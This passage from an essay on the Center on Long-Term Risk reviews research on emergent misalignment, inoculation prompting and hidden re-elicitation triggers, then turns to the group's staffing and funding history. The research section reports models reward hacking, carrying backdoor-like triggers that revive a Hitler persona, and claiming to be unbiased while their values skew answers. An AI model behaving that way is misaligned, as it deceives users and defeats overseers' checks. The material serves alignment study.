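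In the control groups, models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, and insecure code caused less misalignment when the examples put it in an educational context. So the models probably learned more than a habit of writing insecure code. One explanation is that training a model on harmful code written for no good reason makes it more like the kind of assistant that would write such code.

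Mia Taylor, then CLR's interim research director, was first author of *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), written with Betley and three others. Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure used to judge a task without doing what the person who set the task wanted. In one training example, a user asks for a glossary of financial terms and says that more terms will mean a better score. The assistant pads the list with near-duplicates, such as "Inflation" followed by "Price Inflation". Models trained on such examples became broadly misaligned, but models trained on similar examples without the tricks did not. This is more worrying than the result on insecure code, because few developers would deliberately train a model to write harmful code, but many could reward these tricks without noticing.

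The third study went further and trained models on no bad behaviour at all. Anders Cairns Woodruff ran it as a CLR summer fellow, mentored by Taylor. He had noticed that misaligned models tend to express unpopular tastes, so he tried the reverse and trained models to express them, using examples such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment* reports that after this training, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to the original paper's questions 15.9% of the time. Training on popular tastes had a notably smaller effect. Unpopular tastes still caused misalignment when the model expressed them mildly and explained them at length. The results also held for a second model, Qwen2.5-32B.

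A commenter asked whether the model had become evil or had just learned to say unpopular things. Another replied that the standard test for misalignment also counts harmful practical advice, such as unsafe instructions for clearing a jammed pistol. Such advice is harder to explain as unusual taste, although the second commenter had not checked Woodruff's data. Either way, a developer cannot prevent emergent misalignment just by removing obviously harmful examples from the training data.

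About five in six of the model's answers were still acceptable. The experiment therefore shows that the model became more likely to give bad answers, but does not establish a stable malicious character.

### Inoculation prompting

CLR's best-known contribution to solving the problem is inoculation prompting. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) added an instruction asking for the unwanted trait to the training examples, then removed the instruction when they tested the model. The idea is that training changes a model most when the examples are surprising. If an instruction already asks for malice, malicious-looking examples are less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to become malicious in general.

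In a simple demonstration, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths problems that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary training, the model picked up both habits. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was to use capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

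The researchers then used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" with the datasets of insecure code, reward hacks and unpopular tastes. It greatly reduced emergent misalignment in all three cases, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data. To find out whether the meaning of the instruction mattered, they compared four versions on the insecure code:

| Instruction during training | Did it work? |
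|---|---|
| The assistant is malicious and evil | Yes |
| The assistant's code often has a subtle error, but it is otherwise helpful and honest | Yes |
| The assistant writes code, and users often ask it for code | No |
| A meaningless string of characters | No |

The third instruction closely resembles the second but does not mention the error, so the method seems to depend on describing the unwanted behaviour. Small changes in wording also mattered. Instructions that mentioned malice worked better than those that mentioned only evil.

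CLR did most of this work itself. Tan led it, Woodruff developed the dataset of tastes, and Warncke ran the experiments on how the models' habits changed during training. Around the same time, researchers in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published the same technique, which they had tried on models that learn to cheat on programming tests.

Later work suggests that the effect is real and useful outside CLR's own experiments. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that, in three models with 6.9 billion parameters each, the method reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% of answers to 0.2–0.3% and worked better than placebo instructions. Tan and colleagues had tested the method only in training where a model imitates examples, but Anthropic later used it in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards. There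 it reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75–90%, according to a summary in *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026).

The method works less well when a model has to learn a better behavior to replace the bad one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* examines models that agree with users' false claims about arithmetic. Inoculation rarely taught them to reject the claim and give the correct answer.

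### Does inoculation remove a trait or hide it?

Tan and colleagues had already found that a suitable instruction could fairly easily bring back an inoculated trait. Two of Tan's co-authors, Riché and Warncke (2026), pointed out in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that a model may learn a trait only for conversations that contain the training instruction. The trait then seems to vanish when researchers remove the instruction, whatever the instruction was about.

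The researchers tested this in seven setups from earlier papers by training models with irrelevant instructions, such as "You are Elizabeth, a perfume designer in New York." In five setups, irrelevant instructions weakened at least some of the traits. In one they had the opposite effect, and the last was inconclusive. Real inoculation instructions also often weakened the traits the researchers wanted to keep. When the researchers reworded the instruction thousands of times, so that the model's behaviour could not depend on one fixed phrase, the wanted traits usually came back, but the unwanted ones often did too.

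In their insecure-code setup, the instruction describing general malice did not work at all. The one that did work asked for insecure code directly, but if the instruction already produces exactly what the examples show, the model has little left to learn, good or bad. Riché and Warncke used weaker models and only one training run for each result, so this does not refute the original finding on GPT-4.1. They concluded that the earlier results were right in direction but that some effects may have been smaller than they looked. It's to CLR's credit that its own staff published this about their most successful method.

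*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), which Tan also worked on, gives an example of a hidden trait. The researchers used training data that can lead a model to identify as Hitler. With one inoculation instruction, which asked for answers a well-known 20th-century person might have given, no model identified as Hitler in ordinary use. When the researchers put the instruction back, the models did so 90% of the time. With a different inoculation instruction, even prompts that seemed unrelated could bring the identity back. In that experiment, inoculation reduced misaligned answers to the standard questions only from 11% to 6%.

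*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation. The prompts that bring a suppressed behaviour back tend to put the model in an internal state similar to its state during inoculated training, even if the wording is different. So far this is only a correlation, found for two behaviours in one family of models. If it holds more widely, developers will find it hard to list the dangerous prompts in advance, because they cannot recognise them from the text alone.

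Riché and colleagues, all of them at CLR, tried to fix the problem by replacing the instruction with an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a model. The procedure has three steps:

1. Train an adapter on examples of the unwanted trait alone.
2. Freeze it, attach it to the model, and train a second adapter on the real data, which contains both wanted and unwanted traits.
3. Throw the first adapter away and use the model with the second.

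The first adapter already supplies the unwanted trait, so training puts less pressure on the second to learn it. Users never see a model with the first adapter attached, so no leftover instruction should remain to act as a trigger. An adapter can also work for abilities that a model does not yet have and so cannot show on request. In one test, the researchers trained a model on French written in a cipher. With the adapters, it learned to speak French without reliably learning the cipher, whereas with inoculation prompting it still learned the cipher.

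Across nine setups, the basic adapter strongly suppressed unwanted traits and created far fewer accidental triggers than inoculation prompting. An automated search for harmful prompts found no new triggers, though the researchers call this weak evidence. But the basic adapter also suppressed more of the wanted trait. Two versions with more elaborate designs preserved more of that trait, but some of the triggers returned. The average advantage over other methods is uncertain because the confidence intervals are wide. Adapters look like a promising improvement, but developers would still have to choose how much useful behaviour to give up.

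### From bad answers to real conflicts

Most of these studies created misalignment on purpose. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, instead studied how values that models already have influence their work. They found that models' answers to practical questions depend partly on the models' own preferences, for example for morally good outcomes or for the company that developed them, and that models do not always disclose this. When asked for rough numerical estimates, Claude models wrongly claimed in their reasoning to be unbiased, while Qwen models explained how their values had affected the answer. Betley and Treutlein led the study at Truthful AI, another research group, and Warncke contributed. A preference for good outcomes is very different from malice, but the study shows that a model's character can affect its work without the user noticing.

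None of these experiments shows how a more capable system would behave in a real conflict. In the fine-tuning studies, researchers choose the training data, ask the model questions, and have another model grade the answers. The misaligned model has no opponent, nothing to bargain over, and no means of carrying out a threat. It may give cruel answers because it is imitating a stock villain. We do not know whether it would still be cruel if cruelty had drawbacks for it, or whether the trait would persist through the much longer training of a stronger system. *Welfare Diplomacy* did involve opponents and long-term plans, but it did not alter the models' characters. Putting models with malicious personas into a similar game would test CLR's concern more directly.

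Clifton raised this doubt in 2023, before the personas work began. He wrote that it was "a bit unclear" how much CLR could learn from contemporary language models about the systems it wants to influence. He still wanted to start so that CLR would have practice in running evaluations and feedback from other researchers by the time more advanced models arrived. Those are good reasons to start early, but they do not make the results better predictions of how later systems will behave.

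An unpublished study addresses the original worry about spite more closely. In its 2025 review, the Center on Long-Term Risk said that it had investigated whether reinforcement learning on constant-sum games makes models spiteful. In these games, one player's gain is always the other's loss, so a model that learns to win and a model that learns to hurt its opponent will play the same way. They would behave differently only in a later situation where both sides could gain. If this training does make models spiteful, developers might be able to avoid the problem by choosing different games. The Cooperative AI Foundation and the Foresight Institute, two funders of AI research, supported the work.

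The tests for commitments that rule out SPIs connect the experiments with CLR's bargaining theory, but the summer 2026 update gives no results from them. In the same update, CLR announced that the empirical team would narrow its focus from personality traits in general to malevolent personas. The 2026 publications had mostly dealt with teaching a model one trait without another, which is useful for many purposes besides preventing s-risks. Six of that summer's eight fellows were working on personas, and CLR planned to publish a revised agenda soon.

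## Staff, money and missed plans

CLR's staff and leaders have changed often. CLR reported its largest team, about 14 full-time equivalents, for 2021. Its reviews since then do not include a headcount.

| Year reviewed | Leadership at the end of the year | Team | Budget or funding target | Runway | Main shortfall CLR admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Jonas Vollmer | 6 in the London office | $994,000 for 2020 (7.4 posts) | 15 months | Too little written research |
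| 2020 | A new director, on trial | About 10 | $1.83 million for 2021 (13.7 posts) | 6.5 months, or 7.3 with promised grants | Progress mostly internal, reserves well down |
| 2021 | Three lead researchers | About 14 | About 2.8 million Swiss francs for 2022 | 8.8 months | No systematic evaluation of research |
| 2022 | Lead researchers | Not given | 2023 budget cut by 30%, main target $2.17 million | 6 months | Most research not shared with its audience |
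| 2023 | Jesse Clifton | Three left, two joined | Target $770,000 | Not given | Slow community building, "research debt" |
| 2024 | Jesse Clifton | No review | No review | No review | No review |
| 2025 | Tristan Cook, with Niels Warncke leading empirical research | Not given | Target $400,000 | Aim of 12 months | Community building cut back |
| Mid-2026 | No change announced | One joined, one on sabbatical | Not given | Not given | Very limited capacity for work on SPIs |

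### Five leadership arrangements in seven years

In December 2019 the Center on Long-Term Risk wrote that its team lacked a lead researcher with academic experience and management skills. Vollmer left the following June. During 2021 CLR gave three lead researchers, Clifton, Emery Cooper and Daniel Kokotajlo, wide authority to set priorities for themselves and anyone working under them. CLR expected this structure to help it grow, but Kokotajlo left for OpenAI in 2022, and in 2023 CLR replaced the group with a single executive director, Clifton.

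Kokotajlo explained his departure in a testimonial for CLR's late-2022 appeal. He had mostly been forecasting AI progress, which he thought was easier to do inside an AI company. He said he had been "very happy at CLR" and might return one day.

Clifton stepped down in January 2025 because of his doubts about cluelessness. He said he would divide his time between helping CLR with the handover and making grants at Polaris Ventures, a foundation that had long been one of CLR's largest funders (Clifton, 2025). Cook became managing director and Mia Taylor interim research director. Taylor had given herself four months to explore other options before committing to CLR for longer.

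Taylor left at the end of August 2025 for Forethought, another research organisation. She wrote in the summer newsletter that she expected to do more good by working on other longtermist priorities. According to a footnote, this was largely because her ethics differed from CLR's, and she does not hold a suffering-focused view. CLR tells donors that they need not share its ethics to support it. That may well be true, but someone deciding how to spend years of her career has more reason to care about the difference than a donor does.

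Cook stayed on as managing director, with Warncke leading the empirical research and DiGiovanni leading the work on SPIs. CLR has not announced a new research director for both streams, so it again lacks the single head of research that it said in 2019 it needed.

### The summer fellowship

Most of the hires whose source CLR identifies in its reviews came through its summer research fellowship, in which junior researchers work at CLR for about three months. CLR's *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020* reports that 67 people applied for the first fellowship. CLR offered places to 11 people, and all of them accepted, though two postponed until 2021. CLR hired at least four people as a direct result of the fellowship and gave grants to two more.

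The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) had 14 fellows in 2021, in two groups of seven, and three joined the permanent staff. Nine people took part in 2022 and ten in 2023. The 2025 fellowship attracted a record number of applications, but CLR took only four fellows because it wanted to mentor them well. It hired one of them, Daniel Tan. Eight fellows started in June 2026. CLR announced a fellowship for 2024, but it has called the 2023 programme its fourth and the 2025 programme its fifth, so the 2024 one either did not take place or was not counted.

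Cook and Taylor, who took over from Clifton, both started at CLR as fellows, Cook in 2021 and Taylor in 2022. Nicolas Macé, who worked on spite and SPIs, was also a fellow in 2021.

The fellowship lets CLR work with people before offering them a job. This is valuable to CLR, which made two job offers in 2019 but had one candidate decline and the other leave within months. CLR is now trying something similar for SPIs. In August 2026 it planned to run a four-week online course with an optional paid project at the end, which would also help it assess potential hires. The drawback is that experienced staff have to do the mentoring, and CLR keeps losing them.

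### Where the money came from

CLR's budget nearly doubled between 2020 and 2021, but so did the number of posts, so the cost per post stayed at about $134,000. CLR's *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021* sets out spending of 236,000 Swiss francs a month for 2022, or roughly $3.1 million a year, about 70% more than the 2021 budget. CLR attributed the growth in its budget since the move from Berlin mainly to higher salaries in London.

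It could afford this largely because of the Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR), a Swiss non-profit founded in 2019. CERR gave CLR about $1.24 million around 2021, and CLR warned that it "might face serious difficulties" without CERR's continued support. According to the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, CERR changed its name to Polaris Ventures in July 2022. It has since become Macroscopic Ventures. It made about $30 million in grants in 2025, according to the forum's entry *Macroscopic Ventures*. In its profile of the same name on the jobs site Idealist, the foundation reports a staff of 14, about as many as CLR had at its largest.

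CLR's finances at the end of 2021 were weaker than its runway of 8.8 months suggests. CLR said in a footnote to the forum version of the review that its net assets of 2.07 million francs included about 1.2 million that it had yet to receive from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and 270,000 from CERR. Without these grants it had 602,000 francs, enough for about two and a half months. SFF recommends grants to wealthy donors, chiefly Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. CLR therefore depended on two funders, but it named only CERR in the main text.

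A year later CLR had a funding shortfall, which it attributed to "recent events". It cut its planned 2023 budget by 30%, and staff took voluntary pay cuts to extend its runway to six months. CLR did not say which events it meant, but the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed that November, and CERR's money came partly from FTX.

The link was Ruairi Donnelly, who co-founded CERR and was FTX's chief of staff, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Former FTX Executive's Charity Generated Profits From Insider Token Prices*, a summary of a report by WSJ Pro Bankruptcy. He took $562,000 of his salary in FTX's tokens at 5 cents each and had FTX send them to the foundation as a grant. The foundation made millions of dollars by selling tokens after public trading opened at $1, and an account it held on the exchange was later frozen. In Mintz's *Former FTX Executive's Charity Generated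 Profits From Employee Token Prices*, Donnelly's lawyer replied that the tokens were unpaid wages and had never belonged to FTX, and that nobody had accused Donnelly of misconduct.

FTX was probably not the only problem, because CERR's assets had already lost well over half their value on paper before the exchange failed. The foundation had about $45 million in late 2020 and about $550 million in September 2021, most of it hard to sell, but only around $200 million by July 2022.

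The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) then helped CLR recover. SFF lists a grant of $1,327,000 in the first half of 2023, which was above CLR's minimum goal of $750,000 but short of its main target of $2.17 million. SFF's later grants of $200,000 in 2025 and $362,000 in 2026 were much smaller. CLR's transparency page also lists Coefficient Giving, Community Foundation Ireland and individual donors among its funders, alongside Macroscopic.

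### Advice to its own funder

CLR also advised CERR on where to give its money. Based partly on this advice, CERR made three large commitments by the end of 2021:

- $15 million to establish the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation by advanced AI systems.
- $3 million to Carnegie Mellon University for the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab, led by Vincent Conitzer.
- An investment in Anthropic, then a new company.

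Three CLR staff members also formed the team that set up the Cooperative AI Foundation, and Lewis Hammond, a 2021 CLR fellow, joined them. According to its *Announcements*, the foundation's first major grant was $500,000 for Conitzer's lab at Carnegie Mellon, which works on game theory for AI agents. In 2020 CLR had been exploring whether to found its own academic institute, perhaps on decision theory and AI, and Conitzer's lab may be the closest thing to have come of that idea.

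These commitments may have done more for cooperative AI than CLR's own papers. They totaled at least $18 million, nearly ten times CLR's budget for 2021, and they created institutions that do not depend on CLR. CLR's share of the credit is less clear, since CERR might have made some of the same grants without its advice.

The Center on Long-Term Risk was "ambivalent" about its grant advice. It was happy with the size and rigour of its recommendations but said it had failed to investigate causes and interventions systematically. Instead, it had usually looked into opportunities it heard about through people it already knew. Conitzer, for example, had already worked on SPIs with Oesterheld.

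Donnelly chaired CLR's board in 2021 and 2022, and an early page of the Cooperative AI Foundation lists him as a prospective trustee. He thus had a role at the funder, at the charity that advised it and received its money, and at the largest project that came out of the advice. In the 2021 review, CLR named Donnelly as chair and described its work for CERR without mentioning his connection to the foundation. That connection does not show that the grants were bad, but donors could reasonably have expected the review to disclose it.

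CLR also has a small fund for outside researchers, and evidently had more trouble finding good grants for it than finding donors. At the end of 2019 the fund held $600,000 that CLR had not managed to give away, partly because it could not hire a grants analyst. The balance was $577,000 a year later and about $650,000 at the end of 2021.

### Plans and outcomes

CLR's 2019 list of mistakes is more about management than research. CLR had not foreseen how its new focus on s-risks would change people's daily work, had no reliable routine for annual planning, and had explained the move to London badly to some supporters. It also thought it might have done better to hire "even more slowly", but in 2020 it hired six people for its research team. By then it had the fellowship to help it choose.

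The later reviews contain fewer lists of this kind, but readers can compare each year's plans with the next year's report:

| Plan | Outcome | Reason CLR gave |
|---|---|---|
| Get outside experts to evaluate its research (2021) | Not done that year | Lack of capacity |
| Make malevolence its second focus area (2021) | Less progress than planned | A key person was ill for most of the year |
| Review all policies (2022) | Not done | Lack of operational capacity |
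| Explain its work on AI conflict to outside researchers (2022) | It published a series of posts, which drew little engagement | None |
| Expand community building (2023) | Progress was slow | Departures and uncertain funding |
| Turn "research debt" into publications (2024) | No review that year, and no finished overseer's manual announced since | None |
| Decide whether to open an office in the San Francisco Bay Area (early 2024) | No decision reported in the 2025 review | None |
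| Make three hires (2025) | The review names one, Tan | None |
| Hire one to three empirical researchers, a conceptual researcher and a community coordinator (2026) | By summer, Vili Kohonen had joined the empirical team and CLR had announced neither of the others | None so far |

CLR most often blames missed plans on a lack of capacity. This was clearly a problem in operations, where it reported too few people or delayed projects in 2020, 2021 and 2022. But capacity also depends on what an organisation chooses to do. In the year CLR had no time to get its research evaluated, three of its staff were setting up the Cooperative AI Foundation and others were advising CERR. That may have been the better use of their time, but CLR did not discuss the trade-off.

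CLR planned the missed policy review after adding two policies in response to a staff incident in 2021. Staff also disagreed about how well the board had resolved one incident, but CLR gave no details. A year later, it said that no incidents in 2022 had required new policies. Although policies are easier to fix before anyone needs them, this made the review less urgent.

Much also depended on one or two people, a pattern CLR does not point out. In 2021, one person's illness stalled a whole focus area. At the end of 2020, CLR had wanted a research lead and at least two full-time researchers for each priority area, which would have made such delays less likely.

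Community building had the same weakness. CLR lost its community staff in 2023 and could not replace them immediately because its funding was uncertain. It hired Winston Oswald-Drummond as community manager at the end of that year. More people left in 2024 and 2025, and CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) says CLR kept up only essential functions and gave broader activities a lower priority. This affects research too, because CLR relies on its community programmes to find future hires.

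The people who make CLR's plans also often leave before they can carry them out. Kokotajlo set research priorities for 2022 and left that year. Clifton planned the publications for 2024 and stepped down a few weeks after the year ended. Taylor helped write the plans for 2025 and had left by September. A successor may have good reasons to change direction, but the frequent turnover makes it hard to tell whether CLR dropped a project because it was unpromising or because the person who cared about it had left.

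CLR is still working on its plans for 2026, but it had made only modest progress by the summer. Kohonen joined in June, but Tan had been on sabbatical at another organisation since May and might stay there, so the empirical team may not have grown. CLR also launched a programme in June for affiliates, who work independently on s-risk topics, including some outside its two research streams.

### What outsiders thought

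Two of the four testimonials in the late-2022 appeal are from people who had worked at CLR. Kokotajlo wrote that the best thinking about s-risks and AI cooperation happened at CLR. Michael Aird, a fellow in 2020, praised its culture and said he had used parts of its fellowship as a model for another. Lukas Finnveden, then at Open Philanthropy, said he had learned a lot from CLR's research and considered its focus areas the most important for reducing future suffering.

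Soares was the only one of the four to include a criticism, the remark about dead ends, and he did not say which projects he meant. He also wrote that "it's not like anybody else is even trying to do their job", and thought that any progress in such a difficult area was laudable. This is a good reason to want someone to work on s-risks, but it is weaker evidence of whether CLR does the work well.

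Some outsiders have praised individual pieces of work. S. Jay Olson, who studies extraterrestrial civilisations, called Cook's model of how likely we are to meet aliens "fascinating and complete", and the economist Robin Hanson encouraged Cook to publish it academically. When Clifton announced he was stepping down, a commenter called his departure "a huge loss for the field of AI safety" and said that his 2019 agenda read even better in 2025. Comments on farewell posts tend to be kind, but this one praised a specific document that other researchers can read.

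Large grants are also evidence of what outsiders think of CLR. It received the second-largest grant in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's late 2021 round and the fourth largest in the early 2023 round. However, the fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) explains that the process favours projects that at least one adviser is excited about over projects that every adviser likes. The grants therefore suggest that CLR had at least one strong supporter among the advisers in each round, but not that most of them thought highly of it. The smaller sums since 2025 could mean that this support has weakened, or just that CLR asked for less.
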